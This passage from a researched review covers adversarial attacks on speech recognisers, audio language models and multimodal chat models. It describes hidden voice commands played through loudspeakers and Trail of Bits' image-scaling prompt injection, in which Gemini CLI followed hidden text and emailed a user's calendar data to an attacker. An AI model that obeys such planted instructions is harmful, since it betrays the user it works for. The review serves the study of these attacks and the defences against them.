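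recorded(n) = h(0) · x(n) + h(1) · x(n − 1) + h(2) · x(n − 2) + …

This operation is called convolution. Suppose a perturbation alternates between +8 and −8, and the room has a single echo at half strength. An echo that arrives one sample late overlaps values of the opposite sign and shrinks the perturbation to ±4, while one that arrives two samples late overlaps values of the same sign and increases it to ±12. Sound travels only about 2 centimetres between samples, so moving the phone slightly can turn one case into the other.

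Convolution doesn't cover background noise or compression, so an attacker has to simulate those separately.

### Files that failed in the room

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, a neural network that estimates 50 times a second which letter is being spoken. For each of 100 speech recordings, they picked ten false transcriptions at random. For each of the 1,000 pairs, they found a perturbation that made DeepSpeech output exactly the false text when it received the audio file directly.

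On average, the perturbation's peak was 31 decibels (dB) below the recording's. Every 20 dB is a factor of ten in amplitude, so the perturbation was about a thirty-fifth as large. Making DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as speech took a louder perturbation, at −20 dB. A perturbation quieter than −45 dB was enough to make it output no words for recorded speech.

None of these recordings worked over the air. Even random noise too faint to affect the transcription of ordinary speech could remove the chosen phrase. Carlini and Wagner used EOT to make examples that survived such noise, but the perturbation had to be about 10 dB louder. To survive MP3 compression, it had to be about 15 dB louder, or nearly six times the amplitude. They tested both versions only as files.

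### Adding rooms to the calculation

In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma (2018) played audio through the air that made DeepSpeech transcribe phrases they had chosen. They limited the perturbation to frequencies between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, which small loudspeakers and microphones handle well. They also averaged the attack over impulse responses drawn from a collection of 615 and added random noise.

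They hid "hello world", "open the door" and "ok google" in two four-second music clips. They played the clips in a meeting room, with the microphone half a metre from the loudspeaker, and also broadcast them to a portable FM radio. For every combination of clip and phrase, they found a version that worked ten times out of ten both in the room and over the radio.

That 100% comes from heavy selection. For each combination, they played 500 intermediate versions ten times each, which took more than 18 hours, and reported the quietest one that never failed. A version with a true success rate of 90% has a 12% chance of succeeding in all 20 plays, so some of the reported versions may have succeeded by chance. Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019), in *IMPERIO*, also objected that an attacker would need access to the room to do this.

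The perturbations were between 0.2 and 13.4 dB weaker than the music, so the strongest was almost as strong as the music. Between 32% and 56% of listeners noticed something abnormal, depending on the clip, but none heard the hidden phrase. An earlier attack, *CommanderSong* (2018), hid commands in songs to fool Kaldi, a recogniser with a more traditional design. According to Yakura and Sakuma, its perturbations were always within 2 dB of the music.

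Without impulse responses to simulate the room, Yakura and Sakuma could still make "hello world" survive playback, but the perturbation had to be about 4 dB louder than the music. Adding the impulse responses made it 13 to 16 dB quieter, though still much louder than a perturbation meant only for files.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, tried to make a speech recognizer transcribe full sentences of their choice, using less audible changes to the recordings. They used masking, in which a loud tone hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies. When they kept the perturbation quiet enough for the speech to mask it, 23% of listeners heard noise in the altered recordings, compared with 19% for the originals. Lingvo, the neural network they attacked, transcribed every altered recording as the chosen sentence.

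In simulated rooms, those recordings never worked. Qin and colleagues then optimised new ones over 1,000 simulated rooms and tested them in 100 others, where 63% to 65% produced the exact sentence. This was more reliable than normal speech, since Lingvo transcribed only 31% of ordinary recordings perfectly in the same rooms. But every listener heard noise in the altered recordings. The researchers could make about four-fifths of these recordings quieter, but this cut the success rate to about 50%, and 83% of listeners still heard noise. They acknowledged that the recordings did not fully work through a real loudspeaker.

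Schönherr and colleagues tested their attack on Kaldi in real rooms. They optimised the recordings over random simulated rooms, without measuring the real ones. For each test they made 20 recordings, left out any that were too distorted to play, and played the rest five times each.

| Room | Exact phrase, direct path | Words wrong, direct path | Exact phrase, path blocked | Words wrong, path blocked |
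|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture room, 77 m² | 2 of 20 | 40.0% | 0 of 20 | 71.3% |
| Meeting room, 38 m² | 1 of 20 | 55.3% | 0 of 20 | 62.0% |
| Office, 31 m² | 1 of 20 | 74.0% | 1 of 20 | 82.7% |

"Words wrong" compares the transcription with the attacker's phrase, so lower is better for the attacker. In the blocked tests, the loudspeaker was under a table or, for the office, outside the open door.

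The best result in any room was 5 of 20, in a laboratory with the loudspeaker about 3 metres from the microphone. That attack simulated only the first 512 samples of each impulse response, and it failed completely when the researchers made the room more reverberant. Simulating 8,192 samples gave 2 of 20 at every setting but required a louder perturbation. In tests from 1 to 6 metres, errors generally rose with distance, mostly within the first 2 metres.

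Schönherr and colleagues concluded that a general attack works better than one tailored to the room. The general attack got more words right on average, but each approach produced the exact phrase with 6 of 60 recordings of speech, music and birdsong.

### Newer recognisers and audio models

*There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022) reported fooling OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper with altered audio files, but described doing so over the air as not yet feasible. Attacks played through a loudspeaker have since worked on several newer models.

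In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) attacked Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound. They computed a few seconds of noise that would make the model respond as it would to "Hey Qwen" or to a command, such as one to delete calendar events. When they gave the model the noise as a digital file, the attack worked every time, even with the noise limited to 1% of the maximum amplitude.

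For playback, they raised the limit to 10%, played the noise on a Chromebook and recorded it with an iPhone 15. The success rate was 0%. Simulating time shifts and background noise while computing the attack made no difference. Combining time shifts with random removal of frequency bands raised the rate to 70%, and using all three techniques raised it to 100%. None of these techniques simulates a room, but echoes weaken some frequencies and strengthen others, so removing bands may be a crude substitute.

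The percentages come from running the model with ten random seeds, so they are a better measure of how consistently it responded to a recording than of how often playback would work. The successful recordings were also fragile. Changing the sample rate by 20% reduced the iPhone recording's success rate from 100% to 0%, but didn't affect the original file's.

In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) had less success making the network produce a chosen transcription. He optimised a recording over more than 700 simulated rooms and played it ten times from a portable speaker to a laptop. The best version worked four times, and versions made without simulated rooms never worked. Penalising audible changes unexpectedly helped the attack, but the version with the penalty took 11.5 hours to compute instead of one, so the extra optimisation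 may explain the improvement. Listeners still heard the perturbation as noise.

An attacker who only wants a wrong transcription has an easier task. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered a neural network's internal description of the speech, then used a second network to turn the result back into sound. The table shows the percentage of words that Whisper-small, the model they used to compute the attacks, got wrong when it received the files directly. The low-pass filter removes high frequencies, and AudioPure uses a generative model to clean the recording.

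| Recording | No defence | Low-pass filter | AudioPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 4.8% | 6.5% | 6.2% |
| PGD | 61.1% | 16.3% | 8.4% |
| Fast method with momentum | 77.7% | 39.2% | 27.3% |
| Altered speech description | 75.4% | 68.4% | 70.9% |

Liao and colleagues also played 100 altered recordings through a loudspeaker to smartphones indoors. The recogniser got 78.2% of the words wrong, compared with 7.5% for unaltered recordings played the same way. The file and playback tests used different recordings, so this result doesn't show that playback strengthened the attack. The team didn't play the PGD recordings, but the filter results suggest that playback would have weakened those much more.

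Ten volunteers judged 86% of the altered files indistinguishable from the originals. Attacks usually need an obvious change to the audio to survive playback, so this one is an exception, although it doesn't let the attacker choose what the recogniser transcribes.

In *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio*, Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer (2026) compared small perturbations with newly generated sounds. To make a model mistake a cat for a gunshot, for example, they generated a new meow instead of altering an existing one. They computed both attacks on public audio models and tested them on Audio Flamingo 2, whose audio component was trained separately.

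The researchers played the sounds through a small studio speaker, on a noisy Hollywood street and inside a car. On iPhone recordings, Audio Flamingo 2 gave the attacker's chosen label for 18% to 19% of the generated sounds and 1.25% to 11.8% of the perturbed ones. One of the two sound collections has only ten classes, so random guessing would score about 10% there. The perturbations remained strong after playback against the public models used to compute them, which suggests that poor transfer between models caused much of the loss.

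*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) reports a similar difference for software that identifies people by voice. Synthetic speech generally survives playback better than fine perturbations do, even when the attacker allows for room echoes. The survey also notes that most earlier studies tested attacks only digitally.

Attackers still use measured impulse responses. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025), which aims to protect people's speech from automatic transcription, uses 615 of them. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) adds other people's speech to the simulation as background noise. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) instead trains a neural network to predict how a recording will sound after playback, much as Jan and colleagues did for printed photographs.

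### How sound compares with images

Sound played through the air faces much the same limits as photographed images. In both cases, the subtlest perturbations worked on files but failed after playback or photography. Simulating the path from file to sensor restored much of their success but usually required a larger change. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations for classical music averaged 20 dB below the music, while Yakura and Sakuma's for a Bach cello suite were 0.2 to 9.3 dB below it. The gap of 10 to 20 dB is approximate because the first figure compares peaks and the second compares average power.

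Audio attacks were discovered in a different order, though. Qin and colleagues point out that attackers had already fooled older speech recognisers over the air by synthesising entirely new sounds. Small perturbations of existing recordings came later, and they worked as files before they worked over the air.

Crude attacks are also less useful for speech than for images. In the 2016 photographs, the fast method kept more of its effect than BIM. For speech, Carlini and Wagner found that a single gradient step could cause transcription errors but couldn't produce a chosen phrase, even when the recogniser received the audio directly as a file, because its response is too nonlinear. An attack that aims for a chosen phrase also has to get every word right. In Schönherr and colleagues' lecture room, Kaldi got 60% of the attacker's words right on average, but only two of the 20 recordings produced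 the whole phrase.

Rounding matters much less for sound. If a recording peaks at 10,000, a perturbation 31 dB below it peaks at about 280 levels, so rounding to whole numbers barely changes it. But a numerically small perturbation can still be audible. In Qin and colleagues' listening test, 66% of people heard noise in recordings made with Carlini and Wagner's method, compared with 23% for the masked version, which had no fixed limit on amplitude.

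Sound can go around obstacles and reach many devices at once, whereas an altered sign has to be in a camera's view. Yakura and Sakuma suggested that someone who hijacked a building's loudspeakers could attack every phone inside with one playback. They demonstrated an attack by radio with only one receiver, in the same room, so that test doesn't show how many phones a broadcast would fool.

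## When can an attacker supply the digital input directly?

Many machine-learning systems accept files from strangers, with no camera or microphone in between. Someone who uploads a photograph to a chat model or a social network chooses its pixel values. Spammers and malware writers choose every byte that a filter examines. An AI agent that browses the web also processes pictures from people its user has never met. Even if the agent works from screenshots, those pictures reach it without passing through a camera, although the browser may have rescaled them first.

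An attacker who sends a file can't always choose the numbers that enter the model, because an altered program must still run and an altered email must still deliver its message. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy of such attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes two studies of security software in which methods borrowed from image attacks produced infeasible inputs. Photographs are easier to attack, since almost any grid of whole numbers is a valid picture.

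An attacker may be able to supply digital input directly even when the system uses a camera. The survey of robot safety by Li and colleagues includes an attack that intercepts a camera's data before the operating system processes it.

### From the upload to the model

A service that receives a photograph has to decode the file, often shrinks the picture to save computation, and may compress it again. Each step can weaken a perturbation, but software usually processes the same file the same way every time, whereas a camera's readings vary with light and noise. An attacker who has the same software can test a perturbed image through all of these steps before uploading anything.

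Attackers can also exploit the processing. In an image-scaling attack, a picture turns into a different one when software shrinks it. *Decamouflage* (2020) credits the idea to Xiao and colleagues, who published it in 2019, and *Adversarial RAW* gives the example of a dog that becomes a cat. As *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) explains, the attacker starts with a harmless image S and makes a slight change Δ so that the shrunken version matches a target T:

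minimise ‖Δ‖ subject to shrink(S + Δ) ≈ T

Nearest-neighbour scaling, the simplest way to shrink an image, keeps some pixels and discards the rest. If software uses it to shrink a picture from 1,196 pixels across to 299, it keeps one pixel from each 4-by-4 block and ignores the other 15. An attacker can raise a value in the small picture from 100 to 200 by raising the kept pixel by 100 levels. This raises the block's average, which is roughly what a person sees from a normal distance, by only about 6 levels.

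If the software averaged all 16 pixels instead, the small picture would also change by only 6 levels. To change it by 100, the attacker would have to change the whole block by 100 on average, which anyone could see. In 2020, Quiring and colleagues traced the attack to this unequal use of pixels. Other common scaling methods use several neighbouring pixels but weight some much more heavily than others, so they can be vulnerable too.

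According to *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023), an attacker needs to know only the scaling method and the final size to carry out an image-scaling attack. The attack would work even on a network that resisted every adversarial example, because the scaled image is an ordinary picture that the network labels correctly.

One defence is to average over every pixel when scaling the image. Quiring and colleagues proposed two ways to prevent the attack, but according to *Decamouflage*, they don't fit existing scaling methods, and repairing the image lowers its quality. A defender can also shrink the image, enlarge it again and compare the result with the original, because an attacked image will change far more than an ordinary one.

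Photographing a printed copy would probably ruin the effect, because the camera's pixels wouldn't line up with the few that determine the shrunken image. Scaling can still help a physical attack indirectly. An attacker can hide a visual trigger in a model's training images so that it appears only after the images are shrunk. The model learns to respond to the trigger, and the attacker can later show a physical copy of it to a camera.

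### Hidden instructions in production systems

The security company Trail of Bits applied the technique to AI products in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025). It hid written instructions in images so that the text became readable only after the product shrank the image. In one demonstration, a user gave such an image to Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line assistant, which then emailed the user's calendar data to the attacker. The attack also depended on a configuration that let the assistant use a connected service without asking the user.

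The technique worked on Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone and the AI service Genspark, among others. Products scale images differently, so Trail of Bits first had to send each one test patterns to identify its scaling method.

These models correctly read and followed text that was in their input but that the user couldn't see, so training them to resist small perturbations wouldn't have helped. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them, and showing users exactly what the model receives. It considers the strongest defence to be a system design in which text inside an image can't start a sensitive action unless the user confirms it.

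### Small perturbations against commercial models

Attackers usually have to rely on transfer to fool commercial models with small perturbations. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reported success rates above 90% for its method, M-Attack, against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* tested M-Attack and several later methods on models from 2026. The researchers used 1,000 pairs of photographs and altered one photograph in each pair until five openly available models represented it much like the other. Their method, IAU-FOA, took 300 steps of one level each with ε = 16, much like a long run of BIM with a different loss.

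They then asked each commercial model to describe the altered photograph and the target photograph. GPT-4o scored how similar the two descriptions were, and a score of at least 0.5 out of 1 counted as a success.

| Commercial model | M-Attack | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.5% | 45.4% | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.5% | 72.3% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.9% | 52.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% |
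| Average of six models | 34.8% | 53.7% | 58.9% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | – | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Average of five newer models | – | 41.7% | 45.2% | 66.7% |

M-Attack did far worse here than its 2025 results suggest, though the two studies may have counted success differently. Better attacks have since made up much of the difference. The lower averages in the last row, from August 2026, are only weak evidence that models are becoming more robust, because GPT models, which resisted best, are three of the five newer models but only two of the six older ones. IAU-FOA also did slightly better on Gemini 3.7 Flash than on its predecessor.

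Many of the successes were loose matches. IAU-FOA's average similarity score on the six older models was 0.60. Even if every failed image had scored 0, the successful ones would have averaged only 0.80.

The newer attacks try to avoid depending on details that only the open models respond to. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that matching a full-resolution target from the start makes an attack depend on such details. Their attack starts with a target reduced to 56 pixels across, then moves to 112 and 224. It transferred better than seven earlier attacks to a set of models that included GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.7. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) instead compares images by their coarse and fine frequency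 components. It reports better results than M-Attack-v2 against "thinking" models, which reason before they answer.

IAU-FOA averages its gradients over darker, brighter and tinted copies of the image, an approach similar to EOT. In a smaller test with 100 pairs, leaving this out reduced its success rate from 85.5% to 67.5%. The copies imitate changes in a camera's exposure and colour balance, but the commercial models received the images as digital files, so the result doesn't show whether the perturbations would still work after the image was photographed.

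Ordinary processing weakened the attack without stopping it. On 100 pairs, IAU-FOA succeeded 85.5% of the time with no defence. Its success rate fell to 80.3% with JPEG compression at quality 75, 77.8% with rounding to 4 bits per value, 60.5% with a median filter, and 58.7% with a neural network designed to clean images. All these rates may be somewhat high, since IAU-FOA averaged 75.0% with no defence on the full 1,000 pairs.

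JPEG compression can reduce a weaker attack's success rate much more. In *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), it cut the rate from 16.6% to 8.4% on GPT-4o and from 12.4% to 8.8% on Gemini 2.0.

The photographs in the IAU-FOA tests were only 224 pixels across, so a commercial service would have had little reason to shrink them. An attacker who uploads a file to the service can choose that size, but someone who posts a picture on another company's website may have to accept whatever size the site produces.

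The attack matters when the model acts for someone else, for example by screening posts or choosing products from their pictures. Making a chat model misdescribe your own upload harms nobody. In the tests with IAU-FOA, models only had to give a short description, so the results don't measure how often an agent would then do something harmful.

### How small does a change have to be?

A perturbation limit such as ε = 16 assumes that the attacker has to keep the change faint. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for real attackers who would have to follow that rule. They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit:

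| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change nobody can detect | No convincing example found |
| A given input with any change that preserves its content | A pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| Any input that doesn't look suspicious | A disguise that has to fool a face-recognition camera with guards nearby |
| Any input with the required content | Spam that still advertises something, or malware that still runs |
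| Anything at all | A fake face for unlocking a stolen phone |

A pirate can crop a video or add a border, because viewers want the copy to evade detection and will tolerate the changes. A spammer can design a new image from scratch. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a subtle change may help an attacker avoid discovery for longer. But an attacker who fails with a subtle change can try a bigger one.

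File uploads mostly support their argument. The Trail of Bits images only had to look harmless, because the user had no original to compare them with, and the company could choose pictures that suited the attack. A limit on changes to a randomly chosen photograph wouldn't describe that attacker. Keeping the changes faint matters more when someone alters a picture people know, such as a company's logo.

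At the roadside, an attacker has even less reason to keep to a small ε. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking over a stop sign takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Drivers who want to avoid traffic cameras can use a clear spray meant to overexpose their number plates in photographs. A fallen sign attracts attention, and a road crew may put it back up sooner than anyone would become suspicious of stickers on a standing sign. But stickers are also less reliable, and failed in 28 of the 30 combinations that researchers tried on commercial cars.

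A model that withstands small changes may still fail against larger, harmless-looking ones. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained held up well against changes of up to 0.3 of the pixel range. When Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background around the digits, with no limit on the size of the change, its accuracy fell to 0%. They also drew a line across each digit in a random direction. This attack used no information about the network's weights and needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

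Training for robustness can also make a model perform worse on ordinary inputs. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a robust model was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) compares research papers with three case studies from practice. It concludes that real attackers use simple tactics and that security teams have therefore given defences against adversarial machine learning a low priority.

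One case study involved a commercial phishing-page detector that passes pages it is unsure about to human analysts. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the researchers looked at 4,600 of these uncertain cases and found 100 adversarial examples. The phishers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimisation.

This sample can't rule out gradient attacks, because it contained only pages the detector was uncertain about. A successful attack might have made the detector confident that a page was safe, and the analysts would then never have seen that page.

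*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to machine-learning models that detect network intrusions. Outsiders can't see these models' gradients, and operators don't let them query the models. The paper also cites Apruzzese and colleagues on the lack of concrete evidence that anyone has used gradients to evade intrusion detection.

Attackers have used equally simple methods on cameras. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or showed pictures of somebody else. US prosecutors say that a man in a later fraud case got past the service with wigs.

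Keeping a model's weights secret doesn't necessarily protect it from adversarial image uploads, because IAU-FOA computes gradients only on open models. Its code is also public. For programs, an attacker may not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best.

Simple edits suit attackers who only want to avoid detection. Blurring a bank's logo may stop a detector from recognising it, but blurring a photo of a dog won't make a model describe the dog as an object the attacker has chosen. An attacker who needs a particular wrong answer has more reason to use optimisation, at least when they can submit a file directly. At the roadside, they also have to print the pattern they compute and hope that it fools software they can't inspect.

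### The case for worst-case tests

Digital tests can also check claims about a model. If a developer says that a defence withstands every change up to ε = 8, a single counterexample disproves the claim, even if no real attacker would look for one. Athalye and colleagues circumvented seven of the nine defences they studied from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference, and Vassilev and colleagues cite a later group that circumvented 13 more. These defences had looked sound in weaker tests.

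Ian Goodfellow, who co-invented the fast method, co-wrote the paper with Gilmer but added a partial dissent. He argued that the number of errors matters less to an attacker than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. The fast method finds such errors. He also defended the study of small perturbations as basic research that may later help with security. He and his co-authors had intended the limit as a toy problem whose solutions would carry over to harder ones, but the 2018 paper concedes that the best solutions don't seem to.

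The errors Goodfellow describes are especially useful to attackers who can upload files. Once an attacker has a file that fools a service, they can send it again or share it, and it will probably keep working until the service changes its model or processing. A doctored sign, by contrast, gives a camera a different image each time a car passes.

A test's relevance to security also depends on whether a real attacker could submit the input that the tester used. Someone uploading a photograph can submit any altered image from the test, provided it is an ordinary file and the tester included the service's own processing. The uploader could therefore exploit any failure in the test, if they can find it without the model's weights. Passing the test is less informative, because the uploader can also make larger changes than the tester did.

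With a roadside camera, the digital test can't establish whether an attack would succeed, because someone with stickers can't make all the tester's changes and isn't bound by the tester's limit. A detector could fail the test and still recognise every altered sign, or pass it and miss a sign with a large patch on it. The test can still expose a weak defence, but the developer needs printed signs and a real camera to find out what someone at the roadside could achieve.

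### Physical attacks in NIST's taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues classify evasion attacks mainly by what the attacker knows, not by how the input reaches the model. Their index has entries for evasion and black-box evasion but none for physical attacks. The section on white-box attacks includes a paragraph on "physically realizable attacks", with the eyeglass frames, the stop-sign stickers and *ShapeShifter* as examples. EOT appears under transfer between models, although it is meant to make an attack survive changes in viewpoint.

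The 2016 paper that introduced BIM appears in the taxonomy both as an extension of the fast method and as a physical attack. The taxonomy omits how much less effective BIM's perturbations were in the photographs. It also has no separate heading for attacks that are both physical and black-box, such as the stickers researchers tried on commercial cars.
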